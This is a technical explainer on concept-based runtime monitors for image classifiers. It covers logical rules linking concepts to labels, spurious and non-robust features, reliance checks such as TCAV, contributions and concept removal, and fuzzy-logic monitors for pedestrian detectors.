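The truck rule starts from the label and checks for suitable concepts. Mangal and colleagues describe such rules as formal explanations of a decision. The rule about metallic objects with wheels starts from the concepts and checks for a suitable label. The table shows how the two rules respond to four mistakes, assuming an accurate reader and a fixed comparison list.

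| Image | Label | predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears | Metallic and wheels ⇒ truck or car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | Truck | Fails | Holds |
| Truck | Frog | Holds | Fails |
| Plane | Truck | Holds | Holds |
| Truck | Car | Holds | Holds |

A rule for the label "truck" can only catch images that the network wrongly labels as trucks. If the network labels a truck "frog", a rule for "frog" might catch the error, but the truck rule can't. The truck rule misses the plane because planes have no ears, and catching it would take another comparison, such as wheels > wings. Comparing wheels with wings doesn't help with a truck labelled "car", since both vehicles have wheels.

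Dankworth and Schwalbe use the standard logical terms. "Red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign" states a sufficient condition for the label, and "not octagonal ⇒ not stop sign" states a necessary one. The second is equivalent to "stop sign ⇒ octagonal", so it belongs with the truck rule even though the concept comes before the label. The same is true of hasCon(ears) ⇒ ¬predict(truck), another rule that Mangal and colleagues tried to check.

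Sufficient conditions are harder to write because they have to exclude everything else that shares the concepts. Suppose a rule requires the network to classify anything metallic with wheels as a truck or a car. In a classifier with five classes, of which only truck and car fit, the rule does no harm as long as no other metallic objects with wheels appear. On a real street, it would require the network to call a shopping trolley a truck or a car.

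### Rules taken from annotated images

Mangal and colleagues expect experts to supply the concepts and comparisons in practice. In their case study, they derived both from RIVAL10's annotations, pairing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones for every class, as they did for truck. Hu and colleagues list the relevant concepts for all ten classes, and the last column gives the resulting number of strength predicates.

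| Class | Relevant concepts | Strength predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 72 |
| Car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 45 |
| Plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 56 |
| Ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 65 |
| Cat | ears, coloured eyes, hairy | 45 |
| Dog | long snout, floppy ears, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Equine | long snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 65 |
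| Deer | long snout, horns, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Frog | wet | 17 |
| Bird | wings, beak, patterned | 45 |
| Total | | 522 |

A concept counts as "irrelevant" to a class if annotators marked it on no more than 70% of the class's images. Birds have tails, but "tail" is not on their list of relevant concepts, so the derived rules require wings, beak and pattern each to be stronger than tail. An image of a peacock with its tail spread would probably violate these rules.

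The list for ships includes "wet", by which annotators may have meant the hull or the water around it. If they meant the water, the rules contain a spurious feature. Thirteen of the 65 ship predicates put "wet" above some other concept. A network that recognises ships by the water behind them would easily satisfy these thirteen, while a network that recognises ships by their shape could violate them on an image of a ship in dry dock. Rules taken from training data can therefore include its spurious correlations, and a monitor that uses those rules will tend to pass a network that learned the same correlations. An expert who reads the list can delete "wet" if they notice it.

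Before attempting any proofs, Mangal and colleagues applied a second filter, keeping only predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images, because these are more likely to be meaningful. When they verified CLIP itself, they used 37 rules for truck and 32 for car. The filter removes comparisons that the reader handles badly, but it also removes any rule that the network breaks systematically. If an encoder represented many trucks with stronger ears than wheels, the truck rule would fail the 95% test and be dropped from the specification, even though the fault was real.

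### Rules written by people

An expert can write rules from general knowledge, which avoids the accidents of one dataset. Dankworth and colleagues did this for handwritten digits and German traffic signs. Their stop-sign rule works in both directions:

stop sign ⇔ octagonal ∧ red ∧ STOP symbol

Separating the three conditions is useful only if the reader can distinguish them. Real octagonal signs always carry the word STOP, so a reader trained on photographs could treat the shape and the word as one concept. Dankworth and colleagues therefore generated 7,227 training images that combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

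Careful design of the concepts doesn't guarantee that the rules fit together, however. Two others on the same list are:

speed limit 30 ⇔ circle ∧ white with red border ∧ symbol 30

no entry ⇔ circle ∧ white with red border

Suppose the network labels an image "speed limit 30". If the reader finds a circle and a white face with a red border, the no-entry rule requires the label "no entry". If it doesn't find them, the image violates the speed-limit rule. So every image labeled "speed limit 30" violates at least one rule, however accurate the network and the reader are. The digit rules have a similar conflict, since one requires every eight to have a crossing and another allows crossings only in fours and sevens.

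These conflicts matter less in the study, which measures the share of rules that hold, but a monitor that raised an alarm at any violation would reject every 30 km/h sign. An engineer can find such conflicts before deployment, without any images, by using a logic solver to check for each label whether any combination of concept readings satisfies all the rules.

### Rules proposed by a language model

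Experts are expensive, so several recent systems have a language model write the rules instead. *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier method, Symbol-LLM, which gives the language model only the name of a class. For basophils, a type of white blood cell, this produced conditions such as "presence of allergic response". Basophils take part in allergies, but an allergy isn't visible in a picture of a cell, so no one could check the condition from the image.

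*Concept-RuleNet* addresses this by using a vision-language model to list what appears in a sample of training images. A language model then combines these observations into rules and discards the implausible ones. Sinha and colleagues report up to 50% fewer conditions that the images don't support. However, the rules again depend on the training images. If most ships in the sample are at sea, the vision-language model may well list water, and "wet" could return to the ship rule.

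In *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging* (2026), by contrast, two language models turned radiological knowledge into image classifiers without seeing any images. According to the study, the resulting rules can be wrong, but they cannot rely, without anyone noticing, on hospital, scanner or text markers, which trained x-ray classifiers are known to exploit. This is an advantage for a specification, but it applies only to correlations in the images. A language model may still have learned from text that ships go with water.

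In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a vision-language model proposes a logical rule, and the system tests the rule on objects that a different network has extracted from images.

Even when the knowledge is right, a language model can translate it into the wrong formula. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, measure this by comparing generated formulas with expert ones. They give the language model a description and the full list of variables, then count which combinations of true and false each formula allows. One of their examples is the rule that a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear:

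green ∧ clear ⇒ forward

The formula (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward allows seven of the eight combinations of its three variables, excluding only green, clear and not forward. If a language model instead wrote green ⇒ forward, the formula would also exclude a car waiting at a green light because the road is blocked, leaving six combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues call such a formula strict because it excludes a valid combination. A permissive formula allows every valid combination and some invalid ones. In a monitor, a strict formula causes false alarms and a permissive one misses errors.

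They found that language models often produce formulas similar to the experts', though the results depend on how detailed the description is. They also found that mistakes in a formula can have little effect on the accuracy of a network trained with it. Such mistakes matter more in a monitor because the formula alone determines when it raises an alarm. The benchmark also leaves out a step that monitors need, because it gives the language model the concepts instead of having it choose them.

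### Hidden wheels, toys, painted dogs and frogs

The rules do not cover some unusual but correctly labelled images. If a hedge hides a truck's wheels, neither wheels nor ears are visible, so the truck rule, wheels > ears, compares two absent concepts, and weak cues elsewhere in the picture decide the result. With CLIP the rule may well hold anyway, since the rest of the truck probably resembles a caption about wheels more than one about ears. If the rule fails, the monitor raises a false alarm. The rule that starts from wheels and metal should not apply here, so it would not catch the error if the network labelled this truck "ship".

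A toy truck has wheels, so it satisfies the truck rule, but whether "truck" is the right label depends on what the classifier is for. Users of a photo archive may want toys included among the trucks, while a car's braking system should not treat a toy on the road as a real truck. None of the eighteen concepts distinguishes the two. "Tall" and "long" come closest, but a toy can look as tall as a real truck in a close-up photograph.

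A delivery truck might have a large dog's face painted on its side. Of the roughly seventy caption templates used for each concept, 14 describe drawings, paintings, sketches or cartoons. The "ears" direction is therefore partly a direction for pictures of ears, and a reader that responds strongly to the painted ears is working as designed. If the reading for ears is stronger than the reading for wheels, the monitor raises an alarm, even though the label is right and the reading is defensible. The rule is at fault because it assumes that ears in an image belong to an animal.

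The only concept relevant to frogs is "wet", and all 17 predicates for frogs rank it above one of the other concepts. The list of 18 concepts was not designed around frogs, so the predicates don't describe what a frog looks like, and a wet stone could satisfy all of them. They can still catch some errors. The ship that ResNet18 labelled "frog" in the previous section would violate wet > metallic if the reader found enough metal. But the predicates also require wet > coloured eyes, which a close-up of a red-eyed tree frog on a dry leaf would probably violate. More careful thresholds wouldn't fix this, since the specification needs concepts that distinguish frogs.

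### Rules that usually hold

Most of these examples break rules that are true of typical images. The University of Lübeck's *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints*, a proposal for a student thesis, gives another: "If there is a head, there should usually be a person." The accompanying formula, isHead(region) ⇒ isPerson(region), leaves out "usually", so the head of any dog or statue strictly violates it.

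If a class has many rules, a monitor that requires all of them to hold could reject a large part of its normal inputs. The 95% filter accepts a rule that fails on almost 5% of training images. If 37 rules each failed on 5% of trucks, independently of one another, only about 15% of trucks would satisfy them all. The true share is probably higher, since real violations overlap when one bad wheels reading affects every comparison that involves wheels.

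One remedy is to write the exception into the rule, as in "if the label is truck and the wheels are not hidden, then wheels > ears". This is precise, but it requires a way to detect whether the wheels are hidden, and someone has to anticipate the exception.

Another is to replace yes-or-no truth with degrees. Mangal and colleagues suggest a soft version of the strength predicate without defining one. A simple form would tolerate a small shortfall t:

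rep(con1)(v) > rep(con2)(v) − t

With t = 0.02, a truck with 0.21 for wheels and 0.22 for ears would pass, but one with 0.15 for wheels and 0.22 for ears would not. Fuzzy logic goes further and gives the whole rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Either way, the engineer has to choose a cut-off, and a more tolerant one misses more errors. A sensible cut-off depends on what determines how strongly rule violations correlate with wrong predictions, which the Lübeck proposal lists as an open question.

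### Searching for inputs that break a rule

An engineer can search for a violation rather than wait for one. An ordinary adversarial attack looks for a very small change to an image that changes the network's label. Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed instead attacking a concept-based property, which is a rule that links concepts to labels. For "red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign", the attack looks for a small change after which the network still detects red and octagonal but no longer returns "stop sign".

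Such a violation can occur because the label is wrong although the concepts are right, or because a concept reading is wrong, for example if the change has turned the sign grey and the reader still returns "red". Only the first case is a failure of the classifier. The rule "not octagonal ⇒ not stop sign" is violated differently, by an image that keeps the label "stop sign" although the reader no longer detects an octagon. An ordinary attack would not search for such an image, because the label does not change.

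Dankworth and colleagues tested the idea with five types of network. They expressed each rule as a number between 0 and 1, so that a standard attack algorithm could lower it by adjusting the pixels. They then retrained the networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. For one experiment, they pasted a small coloured rectangle into each traffic-sign image, with a different colour for each class, to encourage the networks to learn a shortcut. The table gives average F1 scores on the original data. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. The last column is a control in which the attack raised rule satisfaction instead of lowering it.

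| Network | No retraining | Ordinary attack | Attack that breaks rules | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Dankworth and colleagues conclude that attacks on rules remove such shortcuts better than ordinary attacks do, but the advantage is small. The ordinary attack and the control each produce nearly all of the same improvement, and for ResNet-8 the scores varied between training runs by more than the 0.02 difference between the two attacks.

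The control suggests a more worrying problem for monitors. On the traffic signs without rectangles, it made the networks misclassify between 86.5% and 100% of the images, depending on the network. Yet Dankworth and colleagues report that these attacked images satisfied more of the rules, on average, than the originals. An attacker who knows the rules can apparently change the label and the concept readings together, so a monitor that counts violations would tend to find fewer on the attacked images than on clean ones.

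## What it means for a classifier to rely on a spurious or non-robust feature

A violation of the truck rule could mean that the network predicted "truck" for a bad reason, depending on what counts as a bad reason and how a concept reading relates to the decision. The bad reason could be a spurious feature, which has no proper connection to the label, or a non-robust feature, which has a connection that a tiny change to the image can break.

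### Spurious features

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious signal as an input feature that encodes the output but has no meaningful connection to the process that generated the data. For example, a hospital's tag on an x-ray of a hand has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. But if most of the young patients in the training set came from one hospital, its tag predicts a young age, and a network can use it to make that prediction. Nothing in the data distinguishes the tag from a legitimate feature, so deciding that it is spurious takes domain expertise.

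Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with photographs of skin lesions, some of which include a coloured bandage beside the lesion. The training set had 1,800 benign and 1,800 malignant lesions. Half of the benign images contained a bandage, but only ten of the malignant ones did, so a training image with a bandage was benign about 99% of the time. In the test set, bandages were equally common in both classes, and the network had low accuracy on malignant lesions with a bandage. With the same imbalance in the test set, overall accuracy would have largely hidden the problem.

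Adebayo and colleagues' definition of a spurious correlation describes only the data, so it leaves open whether a particular network uses the spurious feature. Yang, Lee and colleagues, who built a benchmark from GPT-4o's errors on questions about images, instead say that a spurious correlation occurs when a model relies on such a feature.

### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the formal definitions. The label y is 1 for one class (say, ship) and −1 for the other (anything else). A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. E stands for the average over the data.

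- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still does so under the worst allowed change δ to each image: E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where the minimum runs over all allowed changes.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes one allows. Suppose f is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, with weights u, and the allowed changes have length at most ε. The worst change then lowers y · f(x) by exactly ε‖u‖. If the feature has a usefulness of 0.6 and ‖u‖ is 10, an ε of 0.02 leaves 0.4, so the feature is robust. An ε of 0.1 leaves −0.4, so the attacked feature points to the wrong class on average.

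Ordinary training favours features that help predict the label, whether or not they are robust. Ilyas and colleagues remark that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. To test whether networks learn non-robust features, they changed the pixels of each training image very slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a new target class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the resulting images look wrongly labelled, such as an obvious dog labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

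| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Slightly changed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Slightly changed, each class given one fixed new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The last row is more convincing because everything a person can see in its training images points to the wrong class, so a classifier that learned only visible features would do worse than guessing on the ordinary images. With random labels, a small part of the accuracy may come from robust features, since the changes can add faint traces of the target class.

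A feature can be spurious without being non-robust, and the reverse. The table gives possible examples for the label "ship".

| | Survives tiny changes | Tiny changes can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the ship | Shape of the hull | Faint texture of painted steel |
| Merely accompanies ships | Water behind the ship | Faint noise from the camera used for most ship photographs |

The definitions, however, apply to functions rather than to things in the world. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) applies them to each unit of the layer before the final linear classifier, which in ResNet18 would mean 512 features. A network's internal reading of a concept such as "water" is also a function of the pixels, so it can be non-robust too. An imperceptible change to a photograph of the sea may well alter that reading, even though the sea is still visible. Hu and colleagues count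 vulnerability to adversarial attacks among the defects that their concept analysis should detect.

### What later work changed

Later papers accept that networks can learn from non-robust features but question how much of their adversarial vulnerability this explains. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that some adversarial examples do not exploit such features, citing a construction by Nakkiran. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples adversarial bugs. They are blind spots of one particular set of network weights, and an attack that exploits one neither adds nor removes a feature of the data. A successful attack therefore does not by itself show that a network relies on a non-robust feature.

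*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not only the labels of one classification task.

The definition also has a loophole, which Ilyas and colleagues credit to Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). A feature can be the sum of a robust measurement of the hull and a number that doesn't help prediction but changes greatly when the input changes slightly. The hull measurement makes the sum useful and the added number makes it non-robust, although the sum contains no predictive fragile pattern. Ilyas and colleagues reply that classifiers trained on the relabelled images could not have learned anything from such features, so their experiments support a stronger claim than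 their definition expresses.

Non-robust features are difficult for concept monitors because people have no names for them, so they don't appear in any list of concepts. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of a network that uses these features cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They also argue that different networks tend to learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why an attack on one network often works on another. An attack on ResNet18 might therefore also fool a second network that the monitor uses to detect concepts.

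### Present, encoded or relied on

A person can check whether a photograph contains water by looking at it. The embedding encodes the water if its presence can be recovered from the embedding. The classifier relies on the water if changing it, while keeping everything else fixed, would change the label or its score.

A classifier can encode a feature without relying on it. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, the strength of the hull feature and the strength of the water feature, and the head computes the ship score as 0.5 × hull + 0 × water. The water value can be recovered perfectly from the embedding, but it has no effect on the score. Some methods for repairing classifiers assume that real networks similarly encode the proper features but underuse them. Deep Feature Reweighting, for example, retrains only the last layer on a small set of images in which the spurious feature no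 longer predicts the class. It did not help when Koebler and colleagues tried it on skin lesions and knee x-rays, so the assumption may not hold everywhere.

A spurious feature's presence in every training image does not imply that a classifier relies on it either. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written in each picture. In one training set, the word always matched the class, and in three others they replaced it with a random word at various rates. They then tested the networks on pictures without words, where a network that relied on the words should be less accurate. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the word, including the network trained with words that always matched. For cucumbers, whether the networks relied more on the picture or the word depended on how often the word had matched the class in training.

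Adebayo and colleagues quantify this kind of test with a spurious score. They take images that lack the signal and that the network does not assign to class j, the class paired with the signal in training. They then add the signal to each image, and the score is the share that the network now assigns to class j. They call a network "spurious" if its score exceeds 0.85, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every signal and class they tested. The score measures reliance directly, but only for a signal that the tester knows and can insert.

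### From a broken rule to a wrong reason

To infer from a violation of the truck rule that the network lacked what Mangal and colleagues call the "right" reasons, one has to assume that:

1. the concept readings are right;
2. the specification is right;
3. a violation means that the wrong concepts drove the decision.

The first assumption is doubtful for many concept readers, since Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a probe can score well even when its training data lacks the concept. The reading must also come from the classifier's own embedding, because reading the photograph directly shows whether the concept is present but not whether the classifier encodes it.

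The second assumption fails for the truck with a dog painted on its side, and for the ship rules that treat "wet" as a proper feature of ships. Experts can make such mistakes too. Koebler and colleagues note that specialists often learn visual patterns intuitively and find them hard to put into words. They also note that the line between proper and spurious features is not always clear.

The third assumption can fail even when the other two hold. For example, a classifier might compute the ship score as 2 × hull + 0 × water and predict "ship" when the score is above 1. A photograph of a small ship on a wide sea gives 0.8 for hull and 1 for water. The classifier predicts "ship" with a score of 1.6, but the rule predict(ship) ⇒ hull > water fails because the water value is higher. An engineer who concluded that the classifier relied on water would be wrong, since removing the water would leave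 the score at 1.6. The rule compares only the strengths of the two concepts, while the decision also depends on the weight the classifier gives each one.

### A ship classifier that relies on water

The opposite failure, in which the rule holds although the classifier relies on the wrong concept, is more dangerous because it produces no alarm. Suppose another classifier computes

ship score = 0.5 × hull + 2 × water

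and again predicts "ship" above a threshold of 1. Assume that the readings of hull and water are perfect. The table shows three photographs, with the original rule and its reverse.

| Photograph | Hull | Water | Score | Label | predict(ship) ⇒ hull > water | hull > water ⇒ predict(ship) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at sea | 1.2 | 1 | 2.6 | Ship | Holds | Holds |
| Empty sea | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | Ship | Fails | Holds |
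| Ship in dry dock | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | Not ship | Holds | Fails |

The monitor catches the error on the empty sea, as intended. The ship in dry dock satisfies the first rule vacuously, because the classifier did not predict "ship", but it violates the reverse rule. Using both rules would catch both errors.

Neither rule flags the ship at sea, but the classifier relies on the water here too, because without it the score would be 0.6, below the threshold. To detect this, a monitor has to check how much each feature contributes to the score. The hull contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and the water contributes 2 × 1 = 2, so this photograph violates the rule "if the label is ship, the hull must contribute more than the water".

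A runtime monitor should not necessarily raise an alarm here. The label is correct, so the alarm would be false by the usual measure, and this classifier would violate the contribution rule on most ordinary photographs of ships at sea. The reliance on water is a fault of the classifier as a whole, and it causes errors only when a ship appears without water or water appears without a ship. An engineer would do better to find this fault once, in an audit before deployment, than to receive the same alarm repeatedly.

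### Checks that measure reliance

#### Directional derivatives

Kim and colleagues designed their concept activation vectors for a method called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. It estimates how a class score responds to a small step in the direction of a concept. If z holds the values at one layer for an image, h(z) is the score that the rest of the network computes from them, and v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, the sensitivity is

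S = limit of [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε as ε goes to 0, which equals ∇h(z) · v.

The gradient ∇h(z) gives the change in the score per unit change in each number in z. The TCAV score for a class is the share of that class's images for which S is positive. Kim and colleagues compare this share with one half to decide which vectors to discard as meaningless.

For the ship classifier above, S is 0.5 for hull and 2 for water on every image. The TCAV score uses only the sign of S, so both concepts score 1, even though water has four times the weight of hull. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the size of S.

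ResNet18's linear head has the same limitation. The gradient of the truck score with respect to the embedding is the truck row of the weight table, so S is the same for every image. An engineer can calculate it once before deployment and gains nothing by recalculating it at runtime. In earlier layers, S varies between images, and computing it takes one backward pass from the score to the chosen layer.

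In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely matched the results of removing the captions. Kim and colleagues also showed heatmaps of the important pixels to 50 people, who correctly judged whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a high score to a kind of aneurysm for the mildest grade, although doctors associate it with the next grade. The network often mistook the mildest grade for the next one, so the score is a plausible explanation of that error.

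Kim and colleagues also made a network label random noise and altered photographs as "zebra", and found that these images had different TCAV scores from real zebras. They suggest that such a difference could trigger an alert. Monitors that compare whole profiles of concept relevance use a similar idea. However, a TCAV score is calculated from a set of images, so it can't be used to check a single photograph.

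#### Contributions to the score

A contribution combines the strength of a concept with its weight. For a linear head, the calculation is cheap. A least-squares fit writes the embedding w as a weighted sum of concept directions v₁, v₂ and so on, plus a remainder r:

w = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + r

If a is the head's weights for the class and b its constant, the score is

c₁(a · v₁) + c₂(a · v₂) + … + a · r + b.

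Each of the first terms is the contribution of one concept, and a · r is the part of the score that no named concept accounts for. With 18 concepts and an embedding of 512 numbers, this part could be large. The engineer can tell from a large a · r that the list of concepts is incomplete, but not what is missing.

A feature's contribution also depends on the baseline. The figures of 0.6 and 2 for the ship at sea come from comparing it with an image that has no hull and no water. Koebler and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide the difference between an image's score and the average score among the features. If the average photograph had 0.2 for hull and 0.3 for water, the average score would be 0.7, and the ship at sea would score 1.9 above it. The hull would contribute 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.5 of this difference, and the water would contribute 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4.

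Koebler and colleagues calculated such values for pixels rather than concepts, and grouped the pixels that raised the score into regions. A large vision-language model then used a written description of the class to judge whether each region was relevant. On knee x-rays with hospital tags, 87% of the regions that GPT-4o flagged as spurious contained part of a tag. The figure was 100% for GPT-5 and 42% for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. These percentages don't measure how many tags the models missed.

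They used the method to retrain classifiers, and even then applied it only to some images to save money. They chose the images on which the classifier was most confident, because shortcuts tend to be easy to learn. On the knee x-rays, 56% of the images chosen this way contained a tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images and 2% of the least confident ones. These were training images, on which the tag usually agreed with the label, but the result still suggests that a monitor that raises an alarm only at low confidence would tend to miss decisions based on a shortcut.

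#### Removing a concept

The most direct check removes the concept and runs the classifier again. If v has length 1, an engineer can remove its direction from the embedding w by calculating

w′ = w − (w · v)v

and then passing w′ to the head. For the ship at sea, removing the water gives 0.6, and the label changes.

With a linear head, this takes a few thousand multiplications for each concept, far less than running the encoder. But its accuracy depends on how well the direction isolates the concept. Suppose the directions for hull and water had a cosine similarity of 0.44, like those for "sink" and "toilet". Removing a water reading of 1 would then also lower the hull reading from 1.2 to 0.76, so part of any change in the score would come from the lower hull reading.

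Editing the photograph avoids this problem and also tests the encoder, which the other edit bypasses. However, a person or program has to locate the water and replace it convincingly. Testing 18 concepts takes 18 edited images and 18 extra full runs of the classifier for each input. An edited photograph may also look unlike anything in the training set, and the label could change for that reason alone.

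| Check | What it measures | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Strength predicate | Whether one concept is stronger than another | One reading per concept |
| Directional derivative | The effect of slightly more of a concept | One backward pass, or none for a linear head |
| Contribution | The concept's share of the score | A few multiplications per concept for a linear head |
| Edited embedding | The score without the concept's direction | One run of the later layers per concept |
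| Edited photograph | The score without the concept in the picture | One edit and one full run per concept |

### Features that nobody has named

All of these checks except heatmaps require someone to choose a concept first. Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when the engineer doesn't know which spurious signal to look for. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to x-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. They compared explanations of networks that relied on these signals with explanations of networks that did not.

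TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when those concepts were on its list, but it struggled to detect reliance on the blur even when blur was listed. When the list contained only ordinary concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the concept rankings of networks that relied on the spurious features from those of normal networks. A concept monitor has the same limitation for any feature missing from its list.

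Heatmaps do not require a list, but they raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted tag, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. For the dog photographs and the simplest type of heatmap, the heatmaps scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend deploying a dog classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers for classifiers that relied on a spurious signal.

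| Explanation | Not warned about spurious signals | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the classifier. The explanations made the others more cautious, with a median rating of 3 instead of 4, but a rating of 3 would not keep a faulty classifier out of use.

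Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people notice. They also criticised the similarity measures, one of which gave 0.996 for heatmaps of pure noise and 0.991 for ideal heatmaps. This weakens the heatmap comparison above but does not affect the study with 200 people.

Their alternative replaces the person with a second classifier that takes an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious network. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They used 70 of each to train the second classifier and the other 30 of each to test it, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

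| Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Most influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |

For concept explanations, much of this success came from images that contained the planted signal. Accuracy was between 57.8% and 65.2% on images from the unaffected classes that did not contain the signal.

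Cardozo and colleagues conclude that future methods should try to use this hidden information. Their experiment doesn't show that an engineer can do so when the signal is unknown, because the second classifier learned from 70 networks with the same planted signal as the test networks. An engineer with a single trained network has no such examples.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) instead looks for spurious correlations in a model's weights. It reports that this method can detect and name them without counterexamples, such as photographs of ships on land. An engineer could add these names to the concept list and then test each named concept by removing it from an image.

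## Monitors that check logical rules

A broken rule can be a sign that a network's decision is wrong, though it doesn't explain why the network made that decision. Schwalbe and colleagues tested this in 2022 on detectors that find people in photographs. Their rule was "heads and limbs belong to a person". If a detector's internal layers respond to an arm but its output contains no person there, the detector has probably missed someone. They had partly hidden pedestrians in mind, since a detector may fail when only a few body parts are visible.

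### One rule for every pixel

A detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. It has no outputs for body parts, so Schwalbe and colleagues used their pixel-wise concept models to produce masks for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. To get a person mask in the same form, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, they gave every pixel inside a box the score of that box and every other pixel 0. The rule for a pixel p is then

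body part(p) ⇒ person(p),

where body part(p) stands for eye(p) ∨ arm(p) ∨ wrist(p) ∨ leg(p) ∨ ankle(p). Conspec compares concept strengths over a whole image, whereas this rule refers to positions.

The full version of the rule requires only that a person be close to p. This tolerance is useful because the limb masks are coarse and, after enlargement, often extend past the edge of the person's box. But it takes a lot of memory, so in the main experiments the person had to be at p itself.

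### Truth in degrees

Ordinary logic requires each mask value to be converted to true or false, for example by counting everything from 0.5 upwards as true. An arm value of 0.51 then counts the same as one of 0.99. Fuzzy logic calculates with the original values. Its versions of "and", "or" and "not" agree with ordinary logic when all values are 0 or 1, but there are several ways to define them for values in between. Schwalbe and colleagues considered three standard versions, all of which define "not a" as 1 − a. They read "if a then b" as "not a, or b".

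| Logic | a and b | a or b | Not a, or b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − a + a · b |

Suppose that at one pixel the value is 0.8 for arm, 0 for the other body parts and 0.1 for person. The truth value of the rule is 0.3 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.2 in Gödel logic and 0.28 in product logic. The alarm score is the truth value of the rule's negation, so it is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.72 respectively.

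The choice of logic has more effect when several weak readings occur together. If all five body parts have a value of 0.1, Łukasiewicz logic adds the values and gives "body part" 0.5, Gödel logic takes the largest and gives 0.1, and product logic gives about 0.41.

Another standard implication in fuzzy logic makes the rule completely true whenever a ≤ b. In Gödel logic, its value is otherwise b, so for a background pixel with 0.02 for arm and 0.01 for person, the rule would have a truth value of 0.01 and the alarm score would be 0.99. This implication caused many false alarms at small values in preliminary tests, so Schwalbe and colleagues used "not a, or b", which gives the same pixel an alarm score of 0.02.

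### From pixel scores to an alarm

A pixel monitor raises an alarm wherever the score reaches a threshold. Because the alarm has a position, a car could discard only the suspicious part of the detector's output, or ignore warnings far from its path.

The alarm scores are meaningful only if the mask values are calibrated, so Schwalbe and colleagues corrected the concept models with a Laplace approximation. It treats the plausible weights as a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights, and accounts for this uncertainty in the output. The correction changed little for the Mask R-CNN concept models they went on to use: the largest gap between stated and actual frequency, averaged over the five body parts, fell from 0.146 to 0.140. With a different training loss, the gap was much larger, falling from 0.621 to 0.451.

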